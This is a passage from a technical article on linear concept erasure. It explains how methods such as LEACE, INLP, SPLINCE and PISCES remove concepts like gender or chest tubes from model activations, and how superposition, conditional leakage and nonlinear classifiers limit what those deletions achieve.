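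If it does so with a uniform shift, patients with a tube score 0.77 lower than patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. The average gap between a pneumothorax patient with a tube and a patient with healthy lungs and no tube shrinks from 1 to 0.23. When only the patient without the pneumothorax has a tube, the gap grows to 1.77. The first case is far more common in the data, so overall accuracy usually falls.

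A more powerful deletion method can't avoid the conflict, because the same argument applies to entire distributions as well as to means. If the activations are completely independent of a concept associated with the task, any score computed from them that still carries task information must depend on the concept within some task group. Fair classification researchers already knew this result as the incompatibility of independence and separation.

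Even when the task and the concept are not associated, a deletion can meet the global target but miss the conditional one. Suppose the task and concept labels are independent coin flips, and the activation is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The activation alone gives no information about the concept, but together with the task label it determines the concept exactly.

### Faces and chest radiographs

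He and colleagues tested their results on activations from image models. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Conditional AUROC compares only positive and negative examples with the same task label.

The broader test used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. It covered four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. After LEACE, classifiers trained to recover the concept reached a conditional AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. Most of this recovery came from nonlinear classifiers, which LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover. Linear classifiers test the theorem more directly. On the model CLIP, a linear classifier also given the task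 label averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third. Some of the excess over chance is estimation error, since linear classifiers without the task label also scored slightly above chance on new images.

As the theory predicts, linear task classifiers lost accuracy mainly on comparisons between someone with the concept and someone without it, which accounted for 76–80% of the average loss. The loss from these comparisons was only 0.011 to 0.014 in task AUROC over all pairs, but 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third. He and colleagues estimated this loss from the unedited activations, and their estimates explained 92–96% of its variation across pairs. Someone planning a deletion could therefore check the likely loss first.

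For the medical test, they imagined a hospital that shares activations so that others can train classifiers for pneumothorax, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. They took the activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, using 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The table gives AUROC scores on patients whose images were not used to fit the deletion. The last column shows results for a remedy that He and colleagues propose, described below.

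| What the classifier predicts | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from activations alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

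LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score for pneumothorax by 0.176. About 73% of the loss came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and a patient without one. On the unedited activations, the classifier detected pneumothorax more easily in patients with a tube than in those without. After LEACE, it detected pneumothorax less easily in patients with a tube. The nonlinear classifier's score fell by only 0.021, so most of the diagnostic information remained in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use.

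After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, so the activations reveal something about the tube beyond the diagnosis. A hospital that checked only the population as a whole could miss this privacy problem, because there the activations alone predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone.

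He and colleagues separated the leakage that the theorem makes unavoidable from estimation error by fitting LEACE on the same activations that the hospital would release, so that global guardedness held on them. A linear classifier then scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with one. The linear leakage in this case is real but small, and nonlinear classifiers pose the greater privacy risk.

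One alternative, subtracting from each activation the average shift associated with that patient's own tube label, made matters worse. On the three image models tested, it raised a nonlinear classifier's conditional AUROC to 0.066 to 0.142 above its score on the unedited activations. EleutherAI's warning about edits that depend on each example's label applies here too. The shift includes the part of the group difference that comes from diagnosis, so subtracting it can separate patients with the same diagnosis by whether they have a tube.

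### Keep the task signal, or change the target

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduces SPLINCE, which keeps global guardedness and leaves the activation's covariance with the task unchanged. Among the maps that do both, it is the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activation.

However, SPLINCE doesn't recover any linear information that LEACE loses. In the earlier two-dimensional example, LEACE returned (0.6·x₂, x₂) and the covariance-preserving map returned (2·x₂, x₂). Both results depend only on x₂, so a linear classifier retrained on either one will make the same predictions, with different weights. The paper proves this in general for classifiers trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). On the chest radiographs, the AUROC of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

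SPLINCE's advantage appears when the later computation is regularised or can't adapt. A fixed readout that adds the two coordinates gets 1.6·x₂ after LEACE and 3·x₂ after SPLINCE. Inside a language model, all the later layers are fixed unless someone retrains them. The SPLINCE paper tests the method on Llama models, deleting stereotyped gender while preserving factual gender.

Preserving the task covariance requires a larger change to the activations, and that change grows as their covariances with the task and the concept become more alike. In the two-dimensional example, preserving a task covariance of (1, 0.5) required a mean squared change of 2.6. If that covariance were (1, 0.1), which is closer to the concept's (1, 0), the map would have to return (10·x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 89. If the two covariances were parallel, no map could satisfy both conditions. SPLINCE also can't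 avoid conditional leakage when the concept and the task are associated, because it guards the concept globally and keeps the linear task signal, so the theorem of He and colleagues applies.

Task-conditional LEACE, introduced by He and colleagues, computes the covariance with the concept separately within each task group, then applies LEACE's formula to delete both covariance vectors. It does not target the part of the overall difference that exists only because the task groups have different means. In the idealised setting of Kumar and colleagues, it would leave the task coordinates unchanged as long as their averages don't vary with the concept within a task group. Fitting it requires examples labelled for both task and concept, but the result is a single fixed map that needs no labels to apply.

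The method gives up global guardedness, so a linear probe can still predict the concept through the task, and the representation's covariance with the concept stays proportional to its covariance with the task. A hospital that uses it accepts that anyone who can infer the diagnosis can also guess whether the patient has a tube. In return, the loss for linear diagnosis fell from 0.176 to 0.042, while the conditional AUROC for the tube stayed about the same. Some of the gain came from comparisons in which neither patient had a tube, so the classifier's renewed use of tubes as a shortcut doesn't explain all of it.

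The benefit of task-conditional LEACE depends on a strong association and enough data. In the most strongly associated third of the CelebA pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss on comparisons across concept groups. In the least associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two dimensions where LEACE deletes one. The average improvement across all pairs didn't pass the significance test He and colleagues had fixed in advance. In the radiographs, only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which left about 100 for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. This may be why linear classifiers could detect the tube slightly better within diagnosis groups after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE.

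In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) criticized deletion methods as "overzealous" for removing desirable features along with the concept. Their method estimates the concept's subspace and the task's subspace together, but it does not preserve linear guardedness.

### Is losing a correlated feature damage?

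Whether the loss counts as damage depends on the purpose of the deletion, such as which fairness criterion it is meant to meet. Demographic parity requires a classifier to make positive decisions at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds requires the same error rates in every group, so that people with the same true label have the same chance of a positive decision. He et al. describe global guardedness as the linear counterpart of demographic parity, and task-conditional guardedness as the counterpart of equalized odds.

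If the aim is parity, the deletion should also remove task information that is correlated with the concept. Suppose a hiring classifier is trained on past decisions that favoured men. The correlation between gender and the label "hired" then partly reflects discrimination. A method that preserves covariance with that label would preserve some of the discrimination, and task-conditional LEACE would treat it as legitimate task information. Both methods rely on the task label being trustworthy.

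There is much better reason to trust the pneumothorax label, because experts marked the condition on the images. Doctors treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so the association between the two reflects medical practice. Forcing the average scores to match makes illness harder to detect in treated patients. He and colleagues suggest that deleting race or sex globally from medical activations would likewise suppress real differences in how common a disease is.

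Kumar and colleagues instead use a causal definition. A gap in employment counts as a feature of gender if changing an applicant's gender would have changed the gap, even if the gap also predicts job performance. A feature that correlates with gender but isn't affected by it belongs to the task, so deleting it counts as damage. The rule is clear, but applying it requires causal knowledge that activations and labels rarely provide.

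The tilted probe fails both fairness criteria. In the four-point example, the group with the concept began with an average task value 0.75 higher than the other group's. After one round of INLP, its average was 0.96 lower, so the disparity reversed and grew. The deletion also separated two examples that had the same task value.

Kumar and colleagues suggest enforcing fairness on a classifier's predictions instead of its activations, because the requirement is clearer and easier to check there. This works for an employer who controls the final decision, but not for a hospital that shares activations, because the recipients train the classifiers.

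## What else is stored along the deleted directions?

Deleting a concept's direction can damage features that are uncorrelated with the concept. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Deleting one direction therefore removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

### Why features share directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how superposition arises by training small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Each feature was zero on most inputs and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With x for the list and W for a matrix whose columns are the feature directions, the network computes

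h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector h has fewer dimensions than x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias b is a list of learned constants. Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as h had dimensions and dropped the least important ones. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were often active, but stored more features than h had dimensions when they were rarely active.

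In the smallest case, two features share a single number. The network stores one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, so h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, as long as only one is active. When both are active, h contains only their difference. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on 0.25% of inputs, so storing the extra feature causes only a small, rare error.

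Five equally important features in two dimensions form a pentagon. Each feature's direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features farther away. When only one feature is active, the readouts of the far features receive −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero, so they add no error. The neighbours' readouts receive 0.31, which a negative bias can push below zero.

A deletion has no such filter. If the features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, deleting the direction of feature 1 changes the readout of feature 3. Before the bias is added, that readout used to receive 1 from feature 3 and 0.31 from feature 2. It now receives 0.35 from feature 3 and 0.56 from feature 2, so it responds more strongly to feature 2 than to feature 3. The ReLU had made the overlap between features 1 and 3 harmless, but because of that overlap, deleting the direction of feature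 1 also removes part of feature 3.

### How much another feature loses

Let v be the deleted direction and u the direction of another feature, both of length one, with cosine ρ = u·v. The deletion turns u into u − ρv, whose squared length is

‖u − ρv‖² = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

A feature whose cosine with v is 0.1 loses 1% of its squared length, one with 0.6 loses 36%, and one with 0.9 loses 81%. A negative cosine causes the same loss as a positive one of the same size. A readout along u shrinks by the same factor, since u·(u − ρv) is also 1 − ρ². In the hiring example, management experience had a cosine of 0.8 with the gender direction, so its effect fell to 0.36. Deleting several perpendicular directions removes a fraction of the feature's squared length equal to the sum of its squared cosines with them.

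We can also calculate how much of the features' squared length lies along each direction on average. Suppose a network has N features, each of length one, in d dimensions. Pick any d perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, each feature's squared cosines with these directions add up to 1, so the squared cosines of all N features add up to N, an average of N/d per direction. This ratio is the feature density.

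Many language models have activations of 4,096 numbers. Nobody knows how many features a large model has, but if such a model had 100,000, a direction would carry an average of 24.4 units of squared feature length. When the features fill the space evenly, the target's own direction also carries 24.4 units. Only one of those units belongs to the target, so 96% of the squared feature length that the deletion removes belongs to other features.

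If the 23.4 units are spread evenly over the other 99,999 features, each loses only about 0.0002 of its squared length, which a test of any single feature would probably not detect.

Elhage and colleagues use nearly the same sum to define how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

D = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here W_i is the feature's direction, Ŵ_i is that direction scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including the feature itself. D is 1/2 for two opposite features, 2/5 in the pentagon and about 0.04 in the example with 100,000 features. In their networks, the values of D added up to roughly the number of dimensions when the features were packed efficiently.

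Deleting k of d dimensions removes, on average, k/d of the squared length of a feature in a random direction. Deleting one of the standard BERT model's 768 dimensions removes 0.13%. The 300 rounds of INLP that Ravfogel and colleagues ran on BERT's biography vectors would remove 39%. This is a strong reason to prefer methods that need only one direction, whatever the concept.

### Why the average misleads

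Concepts related to the target can cluster around the deleted direction. Suppose 20 related features each have a cosine of 0.7 with that direction. Each loses 49% of its squared length, so together they account for 9.8 of the 23.4 units. The total is still 23.4, but the remaining 13.6 units are spread over nearly 100,000 other features, where the loss is even harder to notice than before. A test of general ability would miss most of the harm.

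Whether related features cluster depends on how much room the network has. In the toy networks, features that tended to occur together had perpendicular directions where possible. If there wasn't enough room, their directions were side by side. With even less room, the network merged them, storing only the direction (a + b)/√2 for two features a and b, so no deletion could remove one without the other. Features that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions. A target feature may therefore overlap both with features that usually occur with it and with features that never do.

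Rarely active features also get less room. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's features active more often, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it active less often, the others moved closer. A behaviour that a model shows only in unusual situations might therefore lie in a crowded part of the space, although Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

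### Overlap and activity

Two overlapping features interfere with each other only when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure interference as a product of three numbers:

effective interference = ρ × π × M

The first factor is the cosine between the two directions, π is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two features that are never active together have no effective interference, however much their directions overlap. Costa and Tolooshams report the three factors separately because a frequent, weak interaction can have the same effective interference as a rare, strong one.

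They applied the measure to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders were trained on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and had 16,384 features, about 40 of them active at a time. During training, the total overlap between dictionary directions rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training had separated the features that occurred together, while the others overlapped.

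Those harmless overlaps matter again when someone deletes a direction. The deletion subtracts v(v·x) from every activation, including activations in which the target is absent. If u is active with strength a, it contributes ρa to the amount subtracted, whether or not the target ever occurs with it. On its own, u therefore adds

ρ² × (how often u is active) × (its average squared strength when active)

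to the mean squared change. Co-occurrence among the remaining features matters too, because their contributions add up when their cosines with v have the same sign and partly cancel when the signs differ.

This average can hide severe damage to rare features. Suppose one feature has a cosine of 0.6 and is active on one input in 10,000, while another has a cosine of 0.05 and is active on one in 10, both with strength 1. The first adds 0.000036 to the mean squared change and the second adds 0.00025, about seven times as much. But when active, the first feature loses 36% of its squared length and the second loses only 0.25%. LEACE minimises the mean squared change, so it gives little weight to damage to rarely active features.

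None of this shows what a network will do after a deletion. Costa and Tolooshams say that their measure doesn't establish effects on behaviour. The measure also describes a learned dictionary, which may not match the features the network uses.

### Deleting one of two opposite features

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) measured the damage in a network whose features they knew exactly. The network compressed 16 features into four dimensions and reconstructed them through a ReLU. Each feature was present on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. They gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions and drew the other 14 directions at random. They trained only the readout, which is the weights and biases that turn the four numbers back into features.

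They then tried to remove B. The table gives averages over 30 trained networks. The detection score is the AUROC for telling from output B whether B is present, so 0.5 is chance. The errors are mean squared errors.

| Edit | Detection of B | Error on A | Average error on the 15 features other than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
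| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Train output B toward zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Both deletions more than doubled the error on A. The network's estimates of A became less accurate than always outputting zero, which would give an error of about 0.041. A was one of 15 features to be kept, but it accounted for more than a third of the total added error. LEACE's guarantee held for B, but it doesn't cover A, which lay on the same line as B.

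A and B were independent in the data, so correlation can't explain the damage. Training output B toward zero left A fully intact, because one ReLU output can stay at zero on one half of a line while another still responds to the other half. But B was still present in the compressed vector, and resetting a single constant restored much of it.

Samanta and colleagues imposed exactly opposite directions, which are an extreme case. To see how often opposites arise on their own, they let 1,200 small networks learn their own directions. A and B ended up nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9, in 13 of 240 networks when they were independent and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Preventing them from occurring together also made both features slightly rarer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exclusion, but the result agrees with Elhage and colleagues' findings. Whether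 large models contain many such pairs is an open question.

### The price of sparing a feature

If u and v are not on the same line, an oblique map can delete v and leave u exactly as it was. Samanta and colleagues prove that such a map must stretch something else. Write s for the part of u that is perpendicular to v, scaled to length one. Then

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·s

Apply a linear map P that sends v to zero and leaves u unchanged. The first term disappears, which gives

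u = √(1 − ρ²)·Ps

Since u has length one, Ps must have length 1/√(1 − ρ²), so the map stretches s by that factor. At ρ = 0.6 the factor is 1.25, which a network might tolerate. At ρ = 0.99 it is 7.1, and at ρ = ±1 no such map exists.

The stretching affects whatever else lies along s. At the density in the earlier example, that would be about 24 units of other features, plus any error in the estimates of u and v. At ρ = 0.99, the map turns s into s + 7v, so unrelated features that lie along s produce large movements along v, the direction the edit was meant to clear.

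Accepting imperfect results helps only to a limited extent. Samanta and colleagues extend the proof to maps that shift u a little and leave a little of v behind. If ρ is 0.99 and the map can stretch vectors by at most a factor of two, the shift in u and the remainder of v must still add up to at least 0.71. Leaving both u and v unchanged would give a total of 1.

### Do finer units help?

Researchers hope that each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary represents a single thing. If so, someone could remove a concept by setting its features to zero and converting the rest back into an activation, leaving other concepts intact.

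In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoder features are shared between concepts less than neurons are, but still substantially. They tested the language models Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 on five sets of labelled text, covering parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. In Gemma, about 38% of the neurons on the part-of-speech lists were common to all four parts of speech. With a dictionary of about 16,000 autoencoder features, the share was 18%.

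One study tested deletions by measuring how far the model's accuracy fell on the target concept and subtracting the average fall on the other concepts. It did the same for the model's confidence. On Gemma, this gave 40 comparisons between neurons and autoencoder features for each way of suppressing a concept.

Setting the relevant units to zero was more selective with autoencoder features in only 19 of the 40 comparisons. Autoencoder features did better in 15 of the 20 accuracy comparisons but only 4 of the 20 confidence comparisons. In most of the confidence comparisons, the model lost nearly as much confidence on the other concepts as on the target.

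A gentler method, attenuation via posterior probabilities, was more selective with autoencoder features than with neurons in 38 of the 40 cases. It uses the strength of a unit's activation to estimate the probability that the target concept produced it, then removes that fraction of the activation. If the probability is 0.9, for example, it removes 90%. With a dictionary of about 65,000 features, the selectivity score for named entities rose from 0.079 on neurons to 0.507 on autoencoder features, and for news topics from 0.347 to 0.601.

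The gentler method also did the least harm to the model's general ability to predict text, measured by the rise in perplexity. In the part-of-speech test, zeroing neurons raised perplexity by 22.9, zeroing features from the larger dictionary raised it by 1.7, and applying the gentler method to those features raised it by 0.3.

Finer units therefore help most when the edit also depends on how active they are. A fixed projection can't adjust to activity, because it removes the same share of a component every time. However, Fereidouni and colleagues tested autoencoder features against neurons, not against a difference in means or LEACE, so their results don't show that autoencoder features work better than a well-chosen direction.

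### Editing features in the weights

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) use dictionary features to edit a model permanently. Their method, PISCES, works on the model's MLP layers, which seem to store much of its factual knowledge. Each layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split each of these vectors into features and looks for features that promote words related to the concept, such as the names of characters in *Harry Potter*. It edits only the vectors in which those features are strong, then puts them back into the model.

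PISCES sets the chosen features to negative values instead of zero, so it pushes against the concept as well as removing it. Editing only a few vectors limits the total error, because the autoencoder never reproduces a vector perfectly and the errors accumulate.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts and tested the edited models on the concept itself, on similar subjects (such as *The Lord of the Rings* for *Harry Potter*) and on general knowledge, measured with MMLU. They compared PISCES with several other methods, including ELM and RMU, which remove knowledge by further training. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's.

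| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |

The damage was concentrated in subjects related to the target concept, as we would expect if related features cluster. On Llama, PISCES preserved 99.4% of general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, but reduced accuracy on similar subjects by an eighth. Testing on MMLU alone would have made the edit look almost perfectly specific. With ELM, the gap between general knowledge and similar subjects was 27 percentage points.

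PISCES was clearly more specific than the alternatives on Gemma. On Llama, its lead over RMU was well within the margin of error, so using dictionary features gave no measurable advantage in specificity. Across the eleven concepts on Gemma, erasure worked better when the chosen features matched the concept closely, and the model lost more general knowledge when PISCES had to edit many features. PISCES did well on golf and baseball, which had clear features in the dictionary, and worse on uranium, which lacked them.

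### Protecting a list of concepts

Another approach is to specify which concepts must survive and design the edit to preserve them. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for text-to-image models. These models turn the prompt into vectors, and matrices in their attention layers carry information from those vectors to the part that generates the image. An erasure method can change one of these matrices, W₀, so that it maps the vector c of an unwanted concept to the same output as a harmless substitute.

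An earlier eraser, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), chooses the new matrix by least squares, which balances errors on the erased concept against errors on the kept ones. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that with UCE, if a kept concept overlaps with the erased one by at least λ, in coordinates that take account of the whole list of concepts, its output must shift by at least λ times as much as the erased concept's.

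Their own method requires the change to the matrix, ΔW, to satisfy

ΔW·C = 0

where the columns of C are the vectors of the kept concepts. The new matrix then treats every kept vector, and every weighted sum of kept vectors, exactly as the old one did. The change can act only on the part of c that lies outside the kept subspace. If that part is short, the change has to be large to move c all the way to a distant substitute, just as sparing a single feature required stretching when ρ was close to 1. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing as the substitute the part of c that lies in a subspace of safe concepts. The price is that the erased concept keeps whatever it shares with them.

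They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing each of ten kinds of object in turn, such as churches and golf balls, and running an image classifier on the generated images. Before the edit, the classifier recognised an average of 85.9% of the images of each object. After the new method erased an object, the classifier recognised an average of 0.8% of that object's images, and its recognition of the other nine fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. With UCE, the figures were 7.8% and 6.7 points. With Erased Stable Diffusion, which retrains the model, they were 7.2% and 19.5 points.

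The guarantee of exact preservation covers only vectors in the protected subspace, and the model's actual inputs lie slightly outside it. This is because the model adds information about each word's position in the prompt, and its text encoder mixes information between words. In FLUX, a newer image model, Zhang and colleagues avoided the position problem by editing an earlier layer. The average loss on other objects was then 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for UCE.

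Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, protect kept concepts while the model is drawing. They build on AdaVD, a method that removes the component of an internal vector along the erased concept's direction t. Their version, CARE, records the vectors of M kept concepts as the rows of a matrix B and replaces t with

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

This tilts the deletion away from directions in which the kept concepts have large components. A large γ returns t itself, while a γ near zero leaves mainly the part of t outside the kept subspace. In both methods, a gate weakens the edit when the vector doesn't resemble the target, because a plain deletion damages overlapping features even when the target is absent.

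Upman and colleagues erased the cartoon dog Snoopy and used FID, a distance between sets of images, to measure how much images of other subjects changed. Switching from AdaVD to CARE reduced the distance from 5.72 to 4.43 for Mickey Mouse, from 8.56 to 7.42 for SpongeBob and from 2.32 to 1.95 for dogs. Snoopy was also slightly harder to recognise with CARE. Under both methods, images of legislators changed more than images of Mickey, so the damage didn't depend only on resemblance to Snoopy.

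When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE still preserved other subjects better, but it removed less of Mickey than AdaVD did. The score for how well the images matched Mickey's name was 22.55 with CARE, 19.93 with AdaVD and 26.57 with the unedited model. Upman and colleagues describe this as a shift toward preservation. It is expected from the geometry when an edit leaves shared components alone.

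A list of protected concepts can't cover everything in a space that holds many more features than dimensions. A linear deletion in 4,096 dimensions leaves at most a 4,095-dimensional subspace exactly unchanged. If 100,000 features are spread over the whole space, most will lie at least partly outside that subspace, so the deletion will change them at least slightly. Tests therefore need to include related concepts that were not on the list.

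### Features that need several dimensions

Some language models place features such as the days of the week on a circle, which takes more than one direction to represent. Costa and Tolooshams cite such cycles as cases where overlap between directions reflects a real relationship. For example, Tuesday's direction is close to Monday's because the days are neighbours.

If the seven days lie evenly around the circle, deleting Monday's direction also shortens the other days. Tuesday and Sunday, which have a cosine of 0.62 with Monday, lose 39% of their squared length. Thursday and Friday, on the far side of the circle, have a cosine of −0.90 and lose 81%. Monday moves to zero, but the other six days have six different values along the remaining axis, so a suitable classifier can still identify all seven.

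Removing the day of the week altogether requires deleting the whole plane, which LEACE would find from labelled examples. A concept with seven values can require up to six dimensions, but the averages for the seven days lie on a circle, so they span only two. Deleting the plane removes twice as much of a random feature as deleting a single direction would. It also removes anything else the model represents in that plane, such as whether a day falls on a weekend.

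No linear map can remove Monday without changing the other days. Monday's direction is a weighted sum of Tuesday's and Wednesday's, so a map that leaves those two unchanged also leaves Monday unchanged. Removing Monday alone would require a nonlinear edit that acts only when the activation is close to Monday's place on the circle.

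## Is a deleted concept gone, or only hidden from linear classifiers?

Gender in word vectors has long been the standard case for studying deletions that remove too little. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) computed the differences between the vectors of gendered pairs such as "he" and "she" and found the main directions these differences shared. They set the components of neutral words along those directions to zero. They also made each neutral word equally distant from the male and female words in a pair, so that "programmer", for example, would be no closer to "he" than to "she".

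Gonen and Goldberg (2019) replied in *Lipstick on a Pig* that methods like this only hide the bias. Words that had leaned toward the same gender were still close together after the deletion, because they were also similar along other directions. A clustering algorithm, which groups words by distance without using labels, could therefore still separate male-leaning from female-leaning words, and so could a trained classifier.

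Deleting hand-picked directions can leave a concept detectable even by a linear classifier. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled 15,000 GloVe vectors as male-leaning or female-leaning by their component along "he" minus "she". They then deleted ten hand-picked difference vectors, including "she" minus "he". A linear classifier could still tell the groups apart with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

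"Null It Out" repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests after 35 rounds of INLP. Clustering no longer found the gender groups, and the overlap between the two clusters and the two groups fell from 100% to 0.31%. Male names were no longer significantly closer than female names to words about careers, mathematics or science. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, the nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance, but a small neural network still scored 85.0%. A chance-level score from any one classifier is therefore weak evidence that a concept has gone.

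After the deletion, a word's neighbours also still indicated much of its original gender leaning. For each profession, Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of its 100 nearest words had originally leaned toward one gender. The deletion reduced the correlation between this count and the profession's original leaning only from 0.852 to 0.734. Some of this correlation would remain even after a perfect deletion, because "chemist" would stay near other scientific professions, which also originally leaned male.

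### Predicting professions from biographies

Besides word vectors, researchers test deletions on a task closer to making hiring decisions. They predict a person's profession from a short biography, usually with a logistic regression on BERT's vector for the biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected nearly 400,000 of these biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions.

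The usual measure of bias is the true-positive-rate gap. If the classifier labels 90% of female nurses as nurses but only 70% of male ones, the gap for nursing is 0.20. The root mean square of the gaps over all professions gives a single score.

| Vectors and deletion | Profession accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, LEACE | 79.3%, 77.3% | 0.198, 0.084 |
| BERT, LEACE, refitted classifier | 79.3%, 78.1% | 0.198, 0.158 |
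| BERT, INLP | 80.9%, 75.2% | 0.184, 0.095 |
| Summed word vectors, INLP | 78.1%, 73.0% | 0.184, 0.089 |
| Word counts, INLP | 78.2%, 80.1% | 0.203, 0.124 |

The first two rows, from *LEACE*, use the same edited vectors. Belrose and colleagues don't state clearly how they trained the first classifier, but presumably they used the unedited vectors, since otherwise refitting would make no difference. Refitting raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The gap of 0.084 therefore depended on keeping the old weights. Someone who deletes gender and then trains a new profession classifier, which is the usual order, should expect a gap closer to 0.158.

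The larger gap is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which applies to men and women overall. The gap compares men and women in the same profession, where conditional leakage is possible. The guarantee also covers only the 28 linear scores, not the final step, in which the classifier picks the highest one. We can't tell from the refit alone how much conditional leakage and the final step each contributed to the gap.

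INLP's procedure also retrains the profession classifier on the edited vectors, so LEACE's refitted classifier is the fairer comparison. INLP left a smaller gap (0.095 compared with LEACE's 0.158) but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with 1.2 for LEACE. INLP also had an advantage largely unrelated to the projection itself, because Ravfogel and colleagues trained the gender probe in each round on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession. INLP therefore deleted gender differences within professions, which are what the gap measures.

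Both deletions weakened the correlation between the gap in a profession and the share of women in it, from 0.867 to 0.392 with LEACE (before refitting) and from 0.883 to 0.470 with INLP. De-Arteaga and colleagues had instead tried removing names and pronouns from the text. With summed word vectors, the correlation was 0.71 after that removal and 0.425 after INLP. Much of the information about gender must therefore come from other words.

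### Equal means and different spreads

Two groups can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a deletion leaves a single number for each person, which follows a bell curve centred on zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 3 for men. The means are equal, so the number linearly guards gender, but a value of 6 almost certainly belongs to a man. If the groups are the same size, the best rule is to guess "man" whenever the number is more than 1.57 away from zero. This rule is right for 88% of the women and 60% of the men, or 74% of people overall.

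If the number were independent of gender, it would have the same distribution in both groups, including the same spread and the same extremes. Linear guardedness requires only that the means match. A small neural network can use the rest easily, since two hidden units are enough to compute the distance from zero:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

### How a linear classifier's labels can reveal the concept

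Even a classifier without hidden units can use the difference in spread if it has more than two possible outputs. Suppose it gives three professions the scores −x, 1.57 and x, and picks the highest. Each score is linear and has the same average for men and women. The classifier picks the second profession when x is between −1.57 and 1.57, and one of the other two otherwise. Anyone who sees the predicted profession can guess the person's gender with 74% accuracy.

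*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* gives a construction that recovers the concept completely. Place the activations in a plane, with the concept present in the upper right and lower left quadrants and absent in the other two. If the points lie symmetrically around the centre, both groups have their mean there, and the activations linearly guard the concept. Now give a four-class classifier these weights, one pair for each quadrant:

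α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1), α(1, −1)

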